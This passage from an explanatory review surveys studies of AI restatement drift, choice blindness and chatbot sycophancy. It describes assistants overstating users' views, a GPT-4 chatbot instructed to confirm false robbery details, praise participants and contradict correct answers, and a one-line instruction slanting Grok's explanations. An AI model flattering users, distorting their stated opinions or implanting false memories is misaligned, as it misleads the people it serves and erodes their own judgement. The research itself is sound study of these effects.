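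The researchers measured the drift and the follower links but simulated the rest. They drew people's starting opinions and stubbornness at random, and assumed that users who adopt the AI let it edit every post. They did not measure anyone's opinion before and after reading edited posts. The 8.9 figure is therefore the largest effect in a hypothetical population, and it would not apply to a private conversation, where a restatement reaches only the person who gave the answer.

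### One instruction in X's "Explain this post"

Instructions that users don't normally see can also affect which way the meaning shifts. On X, people can press a button labelled "Explain this post" to get background from Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature using the instructions that X had published. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, with three short claims per explanation, for a total of 1,170 claims. They then used GPT-5.4 to label each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

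When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, more than half supported its position and 4% opposed it. After accounting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% interval of 9 to 38 points.

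The researchers then removed X's guidelines one at a time. Most of the gap came from a guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is slang for unafraid of unpopular opinions). Including it widened the gap by an estimated 20 points, and without it the remaining gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These measurements of what Grok wrote cover only one topic and only posts from 2016. Explaining a post also gives a model more freedom than restating it, because an explanation is supposed to add information. But a company could likewise slant an assistant's restatements with a single sentence of instructions, perhaps without intending to.

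### Hesitant writers come across as surer

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used human readers to test how people understand the new version, which software scores can't show. In the study, 1,501 UK adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and the writer could edit it. A separate group of 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

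With AI, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, as well as more optimistic and less angry. A shift toward extremes can cancel out in the mean of d, because supporters move up and opponents move down. It would appear in the mean of |d|, or in a comparison of each text's distance from the midpoint of the scale.

The effect was largest for people who had sounded unsure. Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points with AI, while those near the top gained 2.6. Part of this difference could be chance, since unusually low ratings are often followed by more ordinary ones. Still, it suggests that rewording changes the meaning of a tentative answer more than that of a confident one.

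The models also made larger changes when they had less information from the person. Across 20 qualities that readers rated, including confidence and clarity, the average change was 4.8 points when a model rewrote the person's full paragraph and 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" it. The change was about 10 points when the model had only the bullet points or the agreement rating. People often give an assistant a short answer, closer to a bullet point than to a finished paragraph, so a restatement that expands on it may have to add more that the person didn't say.

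In a follow-up with new writers, Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction telling the models to preserve the writer's stance, but it did not reliably help. Extremity increased by 7.4 points in one group and 6.2 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

### Summaries of product reviews

A summary has to leave things out, and this can also change the meaning. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o mini labeled each original and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two labels differed in 26.42% of cases.

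That figure is an average across six models and both kinds of text. Averaging the rates that Alessa and colleagues report for each model gives about 22% for reviews and 30% for interviews. Individual rates ranged from 14.5% for Llama 3 8B on reviews to 45.9% for Qwen3 4B on interviews.

Some of these changes are probably labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If its errors on a review and its summary were unrelated, it would mislabel at least one of them in about 15% of pairs, which is close to the lowest rates of change in the study. The actual effect of labelling errors is likely smaller, because a review and its summary are often hard to label in the same way.

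The researchers also tested whether summaries that change the meaning of reviews affect what people want to buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they recruited 70 people to read either original reviews or AI summaries of reviews for products such as headsets and radios. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading a review. The widely reported claim that people are "32% more likely" to buy after reading an AI summary comes from this result, but the difference is 32 percentage points. People were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

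The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary, so the test does not show what an ordinary summary would do. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), breaks down the changes for four of the models. Only about 4% of their review summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which might make people less keen to buy.

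The study also had no group that read accurate summaries, so part of the effect could come from reading something shorter and tidier than a customer's review. A peer reviewer objected that the study did not compare the models with human summarisers, who also choose what to emphasise. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not say which was worse. Their reader test does show that a badly altered summary can affect a decision, but the readers had not written the reviews, so they had no earlier statement of their own to compare with the summary.

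### Editing for others and restating to the author

Readers of an edited post haven't seen the original, so they can't know that the writer first said "maybe" and may misjudge what the writer thinks. A restatement goes back to the person who gave the answer, who knows what they said and can object. Writers can also correct an edited post before publishing it, but those in the study by Röttger and colleagues changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time.

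Someone who asks an assistant to make a post more engaging has asked for changes, and may be happy to sound more enthusiastic. The same drift can be a mistake when an assistant restates a user's answer to its question, because the user didn't ask it to improve the answer.

None of these studies measured drift in restatements from ordinary conversations. To measure it, researchers could separately rate users' answers and the assistant's restatements from chat logs, as in the invented example. The results might well differ from those for edited posts, because an agreeable assistant could exaggerate whichever side the user is on, while an editing model may push everyone toward the same side.

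A restatement also affects the rest of the conversation, because the assistant bases each new reply on the earlier messages, including its own. If the user doesn't correct "you support a ban", the assistant may then suggest how to campaign for one.

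## Why people let an altered version of their view stand

Suppose a user says "maybe" when asked whether they support a ban, and the assistant later writes "you support a ban". The user can reply "I said maybe", but might not. Objecting takes effort, and the assistant may have mentioned the claim only in passing. The user may also not notice that the claim differs from their answer. If they then have to explain or defend the view, it may start to seem like their own. Users who stay silent because objecting takes effort or the claim was made in passing can keep their original opinion. Their opinion is more likely to change if they don't notice the difference or have to explain or defend the view.

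### Saying no takes more work

In spoken conversation, people expect a reply that confirms or rejects a summary, and they notice if none comes. Conversation analysts treat the summary and the reply as a pair, like a question and its answer. Rejecting a summary is harder than confirming it because, as Hak and de Boer explain, a rejection casts doubt on the conversation so far and may suggest that the other person has not followed it properly.

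In Hak and de Boer's recordings of Dutch mental health interviews, no client flatly rejected the counsellor's interpretation, but some confirmed it much more fully than others. One man said that he kept things to himself and then blurted them out, and his counsellor asked whether that made him an introvert. He answered "Yes, one hundred percent", said that things kept simmering in his stomach, and repeated that he was an introvert. Another client was unsure how personal to be in a school evaluation. Her counsellor said that she had "a bit of a separation problem", and she answered only "Yes". When the counsellor rephrased this in everyday words, as a question of how far she should go, she said that she had gone too far.

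Almost all bare yeses like hers came after the counsellor had used a professional term. People may therefore be most likely to let a restatement pass when it contains a label they would not have chosen. The woman whose counsellor called her "subassertive" never disputed the label. She later turned down assertiveness training, but only because she did not want to join a group.

People can go along with someone without believing them. Hak and de Boer also discuss a consultation in which a patient says the pain is in her spleen. When the doctor tells her that she isn't supposed to know where the spleen is, and that she has a pain in the stomach, she replies, "If you say so."

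People do sometimes reject a summary. In one session in *Reformulating and Mirroring in Psychotherapy*, a therapist suggested "cutting yourself off" as a description of how a patient behaved in company. The patient objected that he was only distancing himself from certain people's stupidity, and the therapist withdrew the term. His objection takes up 13 lines of the transcript, when he could have agreed in one word.

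Objecting to a restatement is easier in some ways when typing to an assistant. The user can take an hour to find the right words and does not have to embarrass another person. But ignoring the restatement is easier too, because it leaves no awkward silence. Recordings of spoken interviews therefore can't show how often users of a text assistant would object.

### Assumptions that go unchallenged

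In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game with a running score. Part of a conversation's score is its *presuppositions*, the things the speakers currently take for granted. Unlike baseball players, speakers can often change the score by acting as if it were already different. If someone remarks that even George could win, the others will usually start to take for granted that George is not a favourite, although nobody has said so. Lewis called this adjustment *accommodation*, and it happens only if nobody objects.

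A presupposition is hard to reject because answering yes or no leaves it in place. Suppose the assistant asks, "Would your ban exempt taxis?" Whichever answer the user gives, both sides now take it for granted that the user wants a ban. To reject that, the user has to object to the question instead of answering it.

The compliment in the car-ban reply has the same effect. By calling the user's support "a thoughtful, fairness-minded view", the assistant treats the support as settled and moves on to praising it. A modest user might answer "I wouldn't say thoughtful" without disputing the claim of support.

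Hak and de Boer report the case of a man in a sheltered home who wanted to go back to a psychiatric hospital. He complained that traffic kept him awake and that birds woke him at six. When the visiting nurse remarked that there are birds everywhere, particularly in the countryside, the man laughed and agreed, then mentioned a pain in his head. The nurse's remark was a reason to stay only if he wanted to leave because of the birds. By agreeing with an obvious fact, he let that assumption pass, even though the pain may have been another reason to leave.

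Lewis described how conversations work but did not measure what people believe afterward. People often accept an assumption just to keep a discussion going. A user could spend half an hour designing exemptions to a car ban out of curiosity and still oppose the ban.

### Failing to notice the change

*Choice blindness is* the failure to notice that an answer or choice presented as one's own has been altered. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005. They showed 120 students pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Sometimes they used a magician's trick to hand over the other photograph. Students noticed 13% of these switches immediately and mentioned about another 10% later, according to UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence*.

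The same research group then tried the trick with opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements before participants read out and explained three of their answers. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter also summed up each answer aloud ("so you do agree that..."), which made the procedure very similar to a spoken restatement.

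Participants noticed 41% of the reversals at the time, or 47% including cases where they said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Most participants (69%) missed at least one of their two reversals. Three judges who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their first answer at least once.

The researchers left out ratings of 5, the midpoint, because reversing them changes nothing. The user who said "maybe" to a car ban is probably close to a 5. The study therefore shows that people can miss a complete reversal of an opinion they stated, but not how they react when someone turns their indecision into an opinion.

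### Altered answers before two elections

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested whether altered answers could affect people's voting intentions. Late in Sweden's 2010 election campaign, they asked people about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as petrol taxes. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the original. On average, this changed 6.8 of the 12 answers.

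Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that placed them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points towards that camp on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a control group with unaltered answers.

The researchers also reported that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing sides, but this includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 10% switched from one coalition to the other, and 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. The researchers measured this in a single session and then told participants about the trick, so they could not see whether the changes would have lasted.

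A similar study in Argentina, however, found that altering people's answers hardly changed their voting intentions (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*). Before the 2015 presidential election, the researchers altered the answers of 56 people in person and 2,472 online. People missed 60% of the alterations in person and 55% online. Nobody in the in-person experiment switched candidates. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

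The main reasons people gave in person were strong feelings against the other party and feeling that the questions had missed what they cared about. The Swedish participants who kept their voting intentions often gave similar reasons, such as their ideology or how they had voted before. People can accept a wrong answer on one issue without changing a decision that depends on many other things. A car ban is a single issue, so this protects the user's choice of party more than their view of the ban.

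Some people may also sense an alteration without reporting it. In the Argentine study, online participants felt less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they did not ask to change the altered ones. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. But the altered answers always appeared just past the midpoint of the scale, so people may have felt less confident because the answer on the screen looked lukewarm.

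### Attitudes a week later

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on whether the changes last, run twice in Sweden with 140 and then 232 people. Participants rated 12 political statements on a tablet and went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The software had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants rated the statements again a few minutes later and once more after about a week, before the researchers told them about the trick.

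Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. Minutes later, about 70% of their ratings on those issues were on the opposite side of the midpoint from where they had started. After a week, 41% were still on the opposite side in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% of ratings on issues where the answers had not been altered.

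These percentages may exaggerate the effect, because participants determined which alterations counted as accepted. They were already less confident in the answers whose alterations they accepted, averaging 56 out of 100 in the first experiment, compared with 70 for the answers they corrected. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, corrected or not, because the software chose at random which ones to alter. In that comparison, altering an answer moved the later rating by about 12 or 13 points out of 100 after a few minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

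A change of 5 to 7 points lasting a week is still notable because participants saw each altered answer once and heard no arguments for it. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people partly work out their own opinions from what they believe they have said, much as they would work out someone else's. A participant who rated their agreement at 70 and later saw it marked at 30 has two conflicting pieces of evidence. If they give both equal weight, their next rating will be about 50. A few minutes after the trick, ratings had shifted by roughly this much, about half the distance the software had moved the answer.

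An assistant's restatement is weaker evidence of a person's view than a mark on their own questionnaire. Hardly anyone suspects that a survey form has changed by itself, so participants who noticed a problem usually decided that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Users know that assistants make mistakes, and they can see that the assistant wrote the words "you support a ban".

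### Accepting a flattering description

People can also accept someone else's description of them, as the car-ban user might accept "fairness-minded". In *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage, shortly before the 2016 election. They secretly moved many of the answers towards the middle, then told participants that most of their answers were in the "open-minded" category and asked why that might be.

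Of these participants, 94% justified the description, though only 25% had actually given mostly neutral answers. One person who had favoured Clinton said, "I'd like to think I'm a little moderate." An online version of the study included 498 Americans. Among those whose answers had been altered, 71% of Clinton supporters and 73% of Trump supporters explained why they were open-minded.

Yet in both versions, people with altered answers showed no measurable difference from the control group in how strongly they preferred their candidate overall. A user might likewise enjoy being called fairness-minded, and even explain where the quality comes from, without changing their view of car bans. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy", but they did not test a less flattering label, so it is unclear how much the flattery mattered.

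### Swapped preferences between AI replies

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used the same method on the kind of task that raters do in preference training. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one in each pair. After some choices, a new page showed one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For each person, four of these pages showed the reply they had rejected.

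Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a reply explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of a link to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The study shows that people can miss a swap in written text on a screen, with no experimenter in the room to make objecting awkward. It shows much less about opinions, because participants were judging unfamiliar text written by someone else. Many of the pairs were also probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's original raters only 56% of the time, and someone who barely prefers one reply has little reason to remember which it was. Wu did not ask participants to judge the replies again later, so the experiment did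 not measure whether a swap changed what they thought.

The 9% may also understate how much some participants noticed. Saying explicitly that they had not chosen the reply counted as detection, but criticizing it did not. Some justifications fitted the reply the person had originally picked better than the one on the screen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps at some point, for example in a final questionnaire. Unspoken doubts make no difference to preference training, because a rater who feels uneasy but doesn't object still produces a wrong label. But they could matter a lot for opinions, since a user who silently thinks "that's not what I said" may be unlikely to believe the altered version.

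### Explaining the view as one's own

People can persuade themselves by arguing for a position, which psychologists call *self-persuasion*. In a 1954 experiment that Strandberg and colleagues describe, Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue for predictions, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years. Those who argued for a prediction moved closer to it than people who took no active part, and became more confident. But the participants knew they were arguing for an assigned position, and some may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find.

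In choice blindness experiments, people think they are explaining their own view, which avoids much of this problem. In their two experiments, Strandberg and colleagues asked half the participants only to read out each answer and say what it meant. The others also had to answer a question like "Why do you agree with that statement?" The experimenter did not argue with them or help them.

When people accepted an altered answer, explaining it increased the shift in their views a few minutes later by about 10 points (95% interval 3 to 16). After a week, the shift was about 20 points for those who had explained the answer and 10 points for those who had only read it aloud.

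People who had to explain an altered answer also corrected it somewhat more often (53% of the time against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), though these differences could be due to chance. When the researchers counted all altered answers, including corrected ones, explaining added only about three points to the shift, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Asking for reasons may therefore help some people catch the error while making it more convincing to those who don't.

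It is also unclear which aspect of explaining matters. In the second experiment, participants who gave longer explanations for an accepted answer did not shift more. Among people who eventually corrected the answer, however, those who took longer to do so moved slightly further towards the false position. The researchers had the impression that these people often began to argue for the altered answer before realising it was wrong. If so, a late correction may not completely undo the effect.

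People's views may also be influenced by who they are talking to. In "Saying Is Believing" (1978), the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes asked students to describe a man to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students adapted their descriptions to the listener, and their later memories and impressions of the man shifted to match what they had said. A user might similarly emphasise the benefits of a ban when talking to an assistant that seems to approve of it, and then remember mainly those benefits. But the effect may be weaker for opinions on local traffic, because people know their own opinions far better than the students knew the stranger they described.

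### Who is likely to notice

People notice changes to strong opinions more easily. In both of the week-long experiments, participants were more likely to correct answers they had given with confidence, and in the study of moral statements they noticed more reversals when their ratings were extreme. But reversing an extreme rating moves it further (for example, from 9 to 1 instead of from 6 to 4), so part of the difference may come from the size of the change. Even at the ends of the scale, people missed 31% of the reversals.

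Whether people notice an altered answer seems to depend on how strongly they feel about the particular issue. In the Swedish election study, people who considered themselves politically engaged or certain of their views were no better than others at spotting altered answers. Someone who follows politics closely may still have only a weak opinion about car bans.

Careful thinking may also help people correct altered answers. In their second experiment, Strandberg and colleagues gave participants three short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten. Participants who solved more of the puzzles corrected more of the altered answers.

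If this pattern holds for chatbots, the users who are least sure of their views are the least likely to notice a change. Röttger and colleagues found that AI rewriting added the most confidence to the writers who had sounded least confident, so these users' answers may also be changed the most. An undecided user may also have a good reason not to object. Someone who has never thought about car bans may find "you support a ban once transit improves" a reasonable suggestion, and accepting it is not necessarily a mistake.

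Users can check a restatement more easily in a chat than in any of these experiments, because their own answer usually stays on the screen just above it. In the experiments, the original answer was hidden or gone. The open-mindedness study suggests that the setting also matters, since people corrected 12% of the alterations they discussed in the paper version and 41% in the online version. Strandberg and colleagues point out that people are used to websites malfunctioning and that the online instructions told participants to check their answers. Few users would check an assistant's summary against their own message unless something seemed wrong.

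### What the car-ban user might do next

Each cause leads to a different prediction about the user who said "Maybe, but the buses here are slow." The table lists these predictions, which are inferred from the evidence above. No experiment has tested them with an assistant.

| Why the user doesn't object | What the user might type next | What the user might tell a neighbour a week later |
|---|---|---|
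| Objecting is too much trouble | "OK. What have other cities done?" | "Maybe, but the buses are slow." |
| The assistant's next question takes the support for granted | "Yes, taxis should be exempt." | "Maybe. Taxis would need an exemption." |
| The user doesn't notice the change | "Yes, exactly." | "I think I'm in favour, if the buses improve." |
| The user explains the view as their own | "Yes, because the air would be cleaner." | "I'm in favour. The air would be much cleaner." |

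The replies in the middle column can be hard to tell apart. "Yes, exactly" could come from a user who missed the change or from one who wants to move on, and a user who starts out discussing taxis may end up arguing for the ban. A researcher could learn more by asking the user, "What did you first say about the ban?" A user who just didn't want to argue should remember saying "maybe", while one who missed the change may remember supporting the ban. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, after people accepted an altered answer, 68% of the answers they later remembered giving had shifted toward the alteration.

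## Experiments in which an assistant agrees with and builds on the user's answers

In most choice blindness experiments, people saw an altered answer on a form or a screen, and nobody told them it was a good answer. An assistant often repeats the user's answer, calls it correct or thoughtful, and adds details of its own. The experiment closest to this behaviour tested people's memories rather than their opinions.

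### A police chatbot and a robbery

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop. After a short game of Pac-Man, three quarters of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery. Five of the questions were misleading, including one about whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot. Either answer leaves the false assumption about the car unchallenged, as with the question about exempting taxis from a car ban.

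The researchers split the participants into four groups of 50. The control group skipped the questions, and a second group answered them in an online survey. A third group answered them in a chat with a scripted "AI police chatbot", which moved on to the next question without comment. The fourth group's chatbot asked the same questions but used GPT-4 to comment on the answers.

One participant in the fourth group answered the question about the camera with "yes". The chatbot replied, "Your answer is correct", and repeated that there had been a camera where the robbers dropped off the car. It added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and possibly the robbers' faces, and called the participant's attention to detail "commendable".

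After another break, everyone answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Chan and colleagues counted any answer on the "yes" side to the five critical questions as a false memory. Participants answered the same questions again a week later.

| Group | False memories soon afterwards | False memories a week later |
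|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of the five critical items. People who talked to the generative chatbot had an average of 1.82 false memories out of five, or 36.4%. The paper sometimes describes the 36.4% as the share of users who were misled, which is a different quantity.

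### What the chatbot's replies added

The two chatbots asked the same questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the replies. People who got replies had 9.6 percentage points more false memories than people who used the scripted chatbot, or about one extra false memory for every two people (p = 0.04). The misleading questions had a larger effect. The scripted chatbot's group, which got the questions without the replies, was already 16 points above the control group and did not differ significantly from the survey group.

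The study cannot show which part of the replies mattered, because the chatbot often confirmed the false detail, repeated it, elaborated on it and praised the participant in a single message. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which human interviewers made false memories more common by confirming false answers, and other research in which repeating a suggestion had the same effect. Either confirmation or repetition could explain the result. A researcher could separate the effects by having one chatbot only repeat the answer, another repeat and praise it, and a third repeat it and add details.

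The chatbot also didn't always agree with people. Its instructions were to confirm the false details and to tell anyone who rejected them that their answer did not fit the evidence or what most people had said. When one participant wrote that they were not sure any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records, though the observation was "still valuable". The participant later reported seeing a tattoo, although no robber had one. Some of the 9.6 points may therefore come from contradicting people who were right, which is closer to pressure than to sycophancy.

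The experiment is still relevant to opinions, because people can also misremember their own earlier answers. A user who says they support a car ban might be more likely to misremember that answer after several replies that confirm and develop it. But the participants saw a stranger's robbery once, in a video they could not pause, and such an event is probably easier to misremember than one's own view of traffic.

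### A week later

The generative chatbot's group had almost exactly as many false memories after a week as on the first day. The other groups' rates had risen but were still lower, with the control group's nearly doubling. The difference between the two chatbot groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused what they had seen with what they had later read or imagined. The first round of follow-up questions, which mentioned a car and a tattoo, may have contributed to this.

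The replies seem to have had a more lasting effect on confidence. After a week, the generative group's confidence in its false memories averaged 1.12 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.79 for the scripted group (p = 0.03). The two groups had not differed significantly on the first day. But any false memory scored at least 1, so the 0.79 average must include people who scored zero because they had none. The measure therefore reflects both how sure people were and whether they had a false memory at all.

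The researchers used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and told it to mislead people. The study shows how such replies can affect memory, but not how often assistants write them.

The same group later studied chatbots that slip false information into a conversation. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 people and again found more false memories. The chatbots also made people less confident in their correct memories, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. In the robbery study, confidence in true memories was about the same in every group. The newer study tested only immediate recall of an article that had no personal importance to the participants, and it was more about misinformation than agreement.

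AI interviews do not have to distort memory. *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), from the Helsinki crime-prevention institute HEUNI, describes a study of children who had watched a staged event. In one experiment, children gave more detailed answers to language models than to human interviewers, and the models' way of building rapport seemed to help them recall the event more accurately later in the interview. A friendly interviewer can evidently get people talking without confirming things that did not happen.

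### Telling people they were right

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* tested whether an approving assistant changes how people judge their own behaviour. In two of its three experiments, about 1,600 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, such as one with a friend or relative. They then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot over eight turns.

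The people who got approval felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the differences between the two groups on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
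| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, where people knew the whole story and had already had time to form a view. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

These judgements did not differ significantly with the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) or with whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. The content may matter more, since approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, and so left out something that might have changed the participant's mind. An assistant could similarly develop a user's reasons for a car ban without mentioning people who depend on their cars.

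Every participant got either approval or disapproval, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from each. The approving chatbot might have made people more sure they were right, the disapproving one might have made them less sure, or both. The researchers considered using a neutral reply, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If that is generally true, an assistant that restates an opinion without comment may also seem to endorse it.

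### Political views and one-sided facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that agreement can make political views more extreme. In three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people's views had the opposite effect. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

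Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately in sycophantic chatbots. The one-sided facts accounted for the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. For the car-ban user, this suggests that praise such as "thoughtful" may do less to change their opinion than an extra argument about clean air. The experiments also don't directly test restatement, because a chatbot can repeat and praise an opinion without offering new facts.

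*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarises the same research as finding that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and that models told to be more sycophantic or more critical had only occasional effects. Experiments in which researchers instruct a chatbot to agree may therefore overstate the influence of assistants in daily use.

### When a sycophantic assistant brings people closer together

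In Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment, 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much of $3 to give a stranger, or whether to support a policy that would raise incomes but also cause inflation. Participants first said which of two ways they were leaning. They then made the decision either without help, after a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with an assistant told to make them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

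Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the user was leaning. Its first replies were about as one-sided as those of 54 other models the researchers tested. Yet the conversations made people's choices less extreme.

To measure this, the researchers compared the average choice of people leaning up (for example, towards giving more money) with that of people leaning down. The effect of the chat on the gap between them is:

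change in gap = shift among people leaning up − shift among people leaning down

After a chat with the ordinary assistant, people leaning up chose 0.113 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no chat, and people leaning down chose 0.103 higher. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by about 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

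The likely explanation is that 38% of the considerations still went against the user's leaning, and users may not have thought of them. Someone leaning towards a car ban already knows the reasons that appeal to them, so one unfamiliar objection can affect them more than two familiar arguments in favour. The assistant also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer, which suggests that they were learning from it.

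With the more sycophantic assistant, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the moderating effect of the ordinary chat disappeared. Choices were about as far apart as if people had not talked to an assistant at all. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. This agrees with Rathje and colleagues' findings on one-sided facts.

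Most of these tasks were choices about money or numbers, such as how much to pay for two bags of coffee. Few people tie their identity to such choices, and political opinions may be harder to moderate. The participants also had to describe a decision and ask for help with it, which can raise new considerations. An assistant that only restates an opinion gives the user nothing new to consider, so it might not have the same moderating effect.

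### Agreeing and opposing chatbots

If agreement reinforces a view, disagreement might change it more often. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed their arguments, supported them, or presented both sides. The participants then discussed the same issue with another person in a text chat. Those who had talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more than the others, but trusted their chatbot less.

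People who had used the supportive chatbot expressed agreement more often when they later talked to a human. They might have copied the chatbot's manner or felt less need to argue. The study averaged fewer than 30 people per group, so it could easily have missed a small effect on opinion. It also had no group that prepared without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the supportive chatbot made people hold on to their views more firmly than they would have anyway.

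Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found no difference between four versions of an AI assistant in how often people changed their ratings. They asked 200 people to discuss stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of the versions, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions about its manner. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

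| Version | Changed their rating | Moved away from neutral | Became less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The first column does not show the direction of the changes, which may have differed between versions. With the objective version, only about half of the changes were moves away from neutral, compared with three quarters for the baseline. These figures are descriptive, and they are uncertain because each version had only about 50 people. A move away from neutral could be, for example, a supporter becoming more enthusiastic or an undecided person picking a side.

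The objective version was more likely than the baseline to make people less confident, but the overall difference among the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. The study had no group that rated the topics without a conversation, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from agreement.

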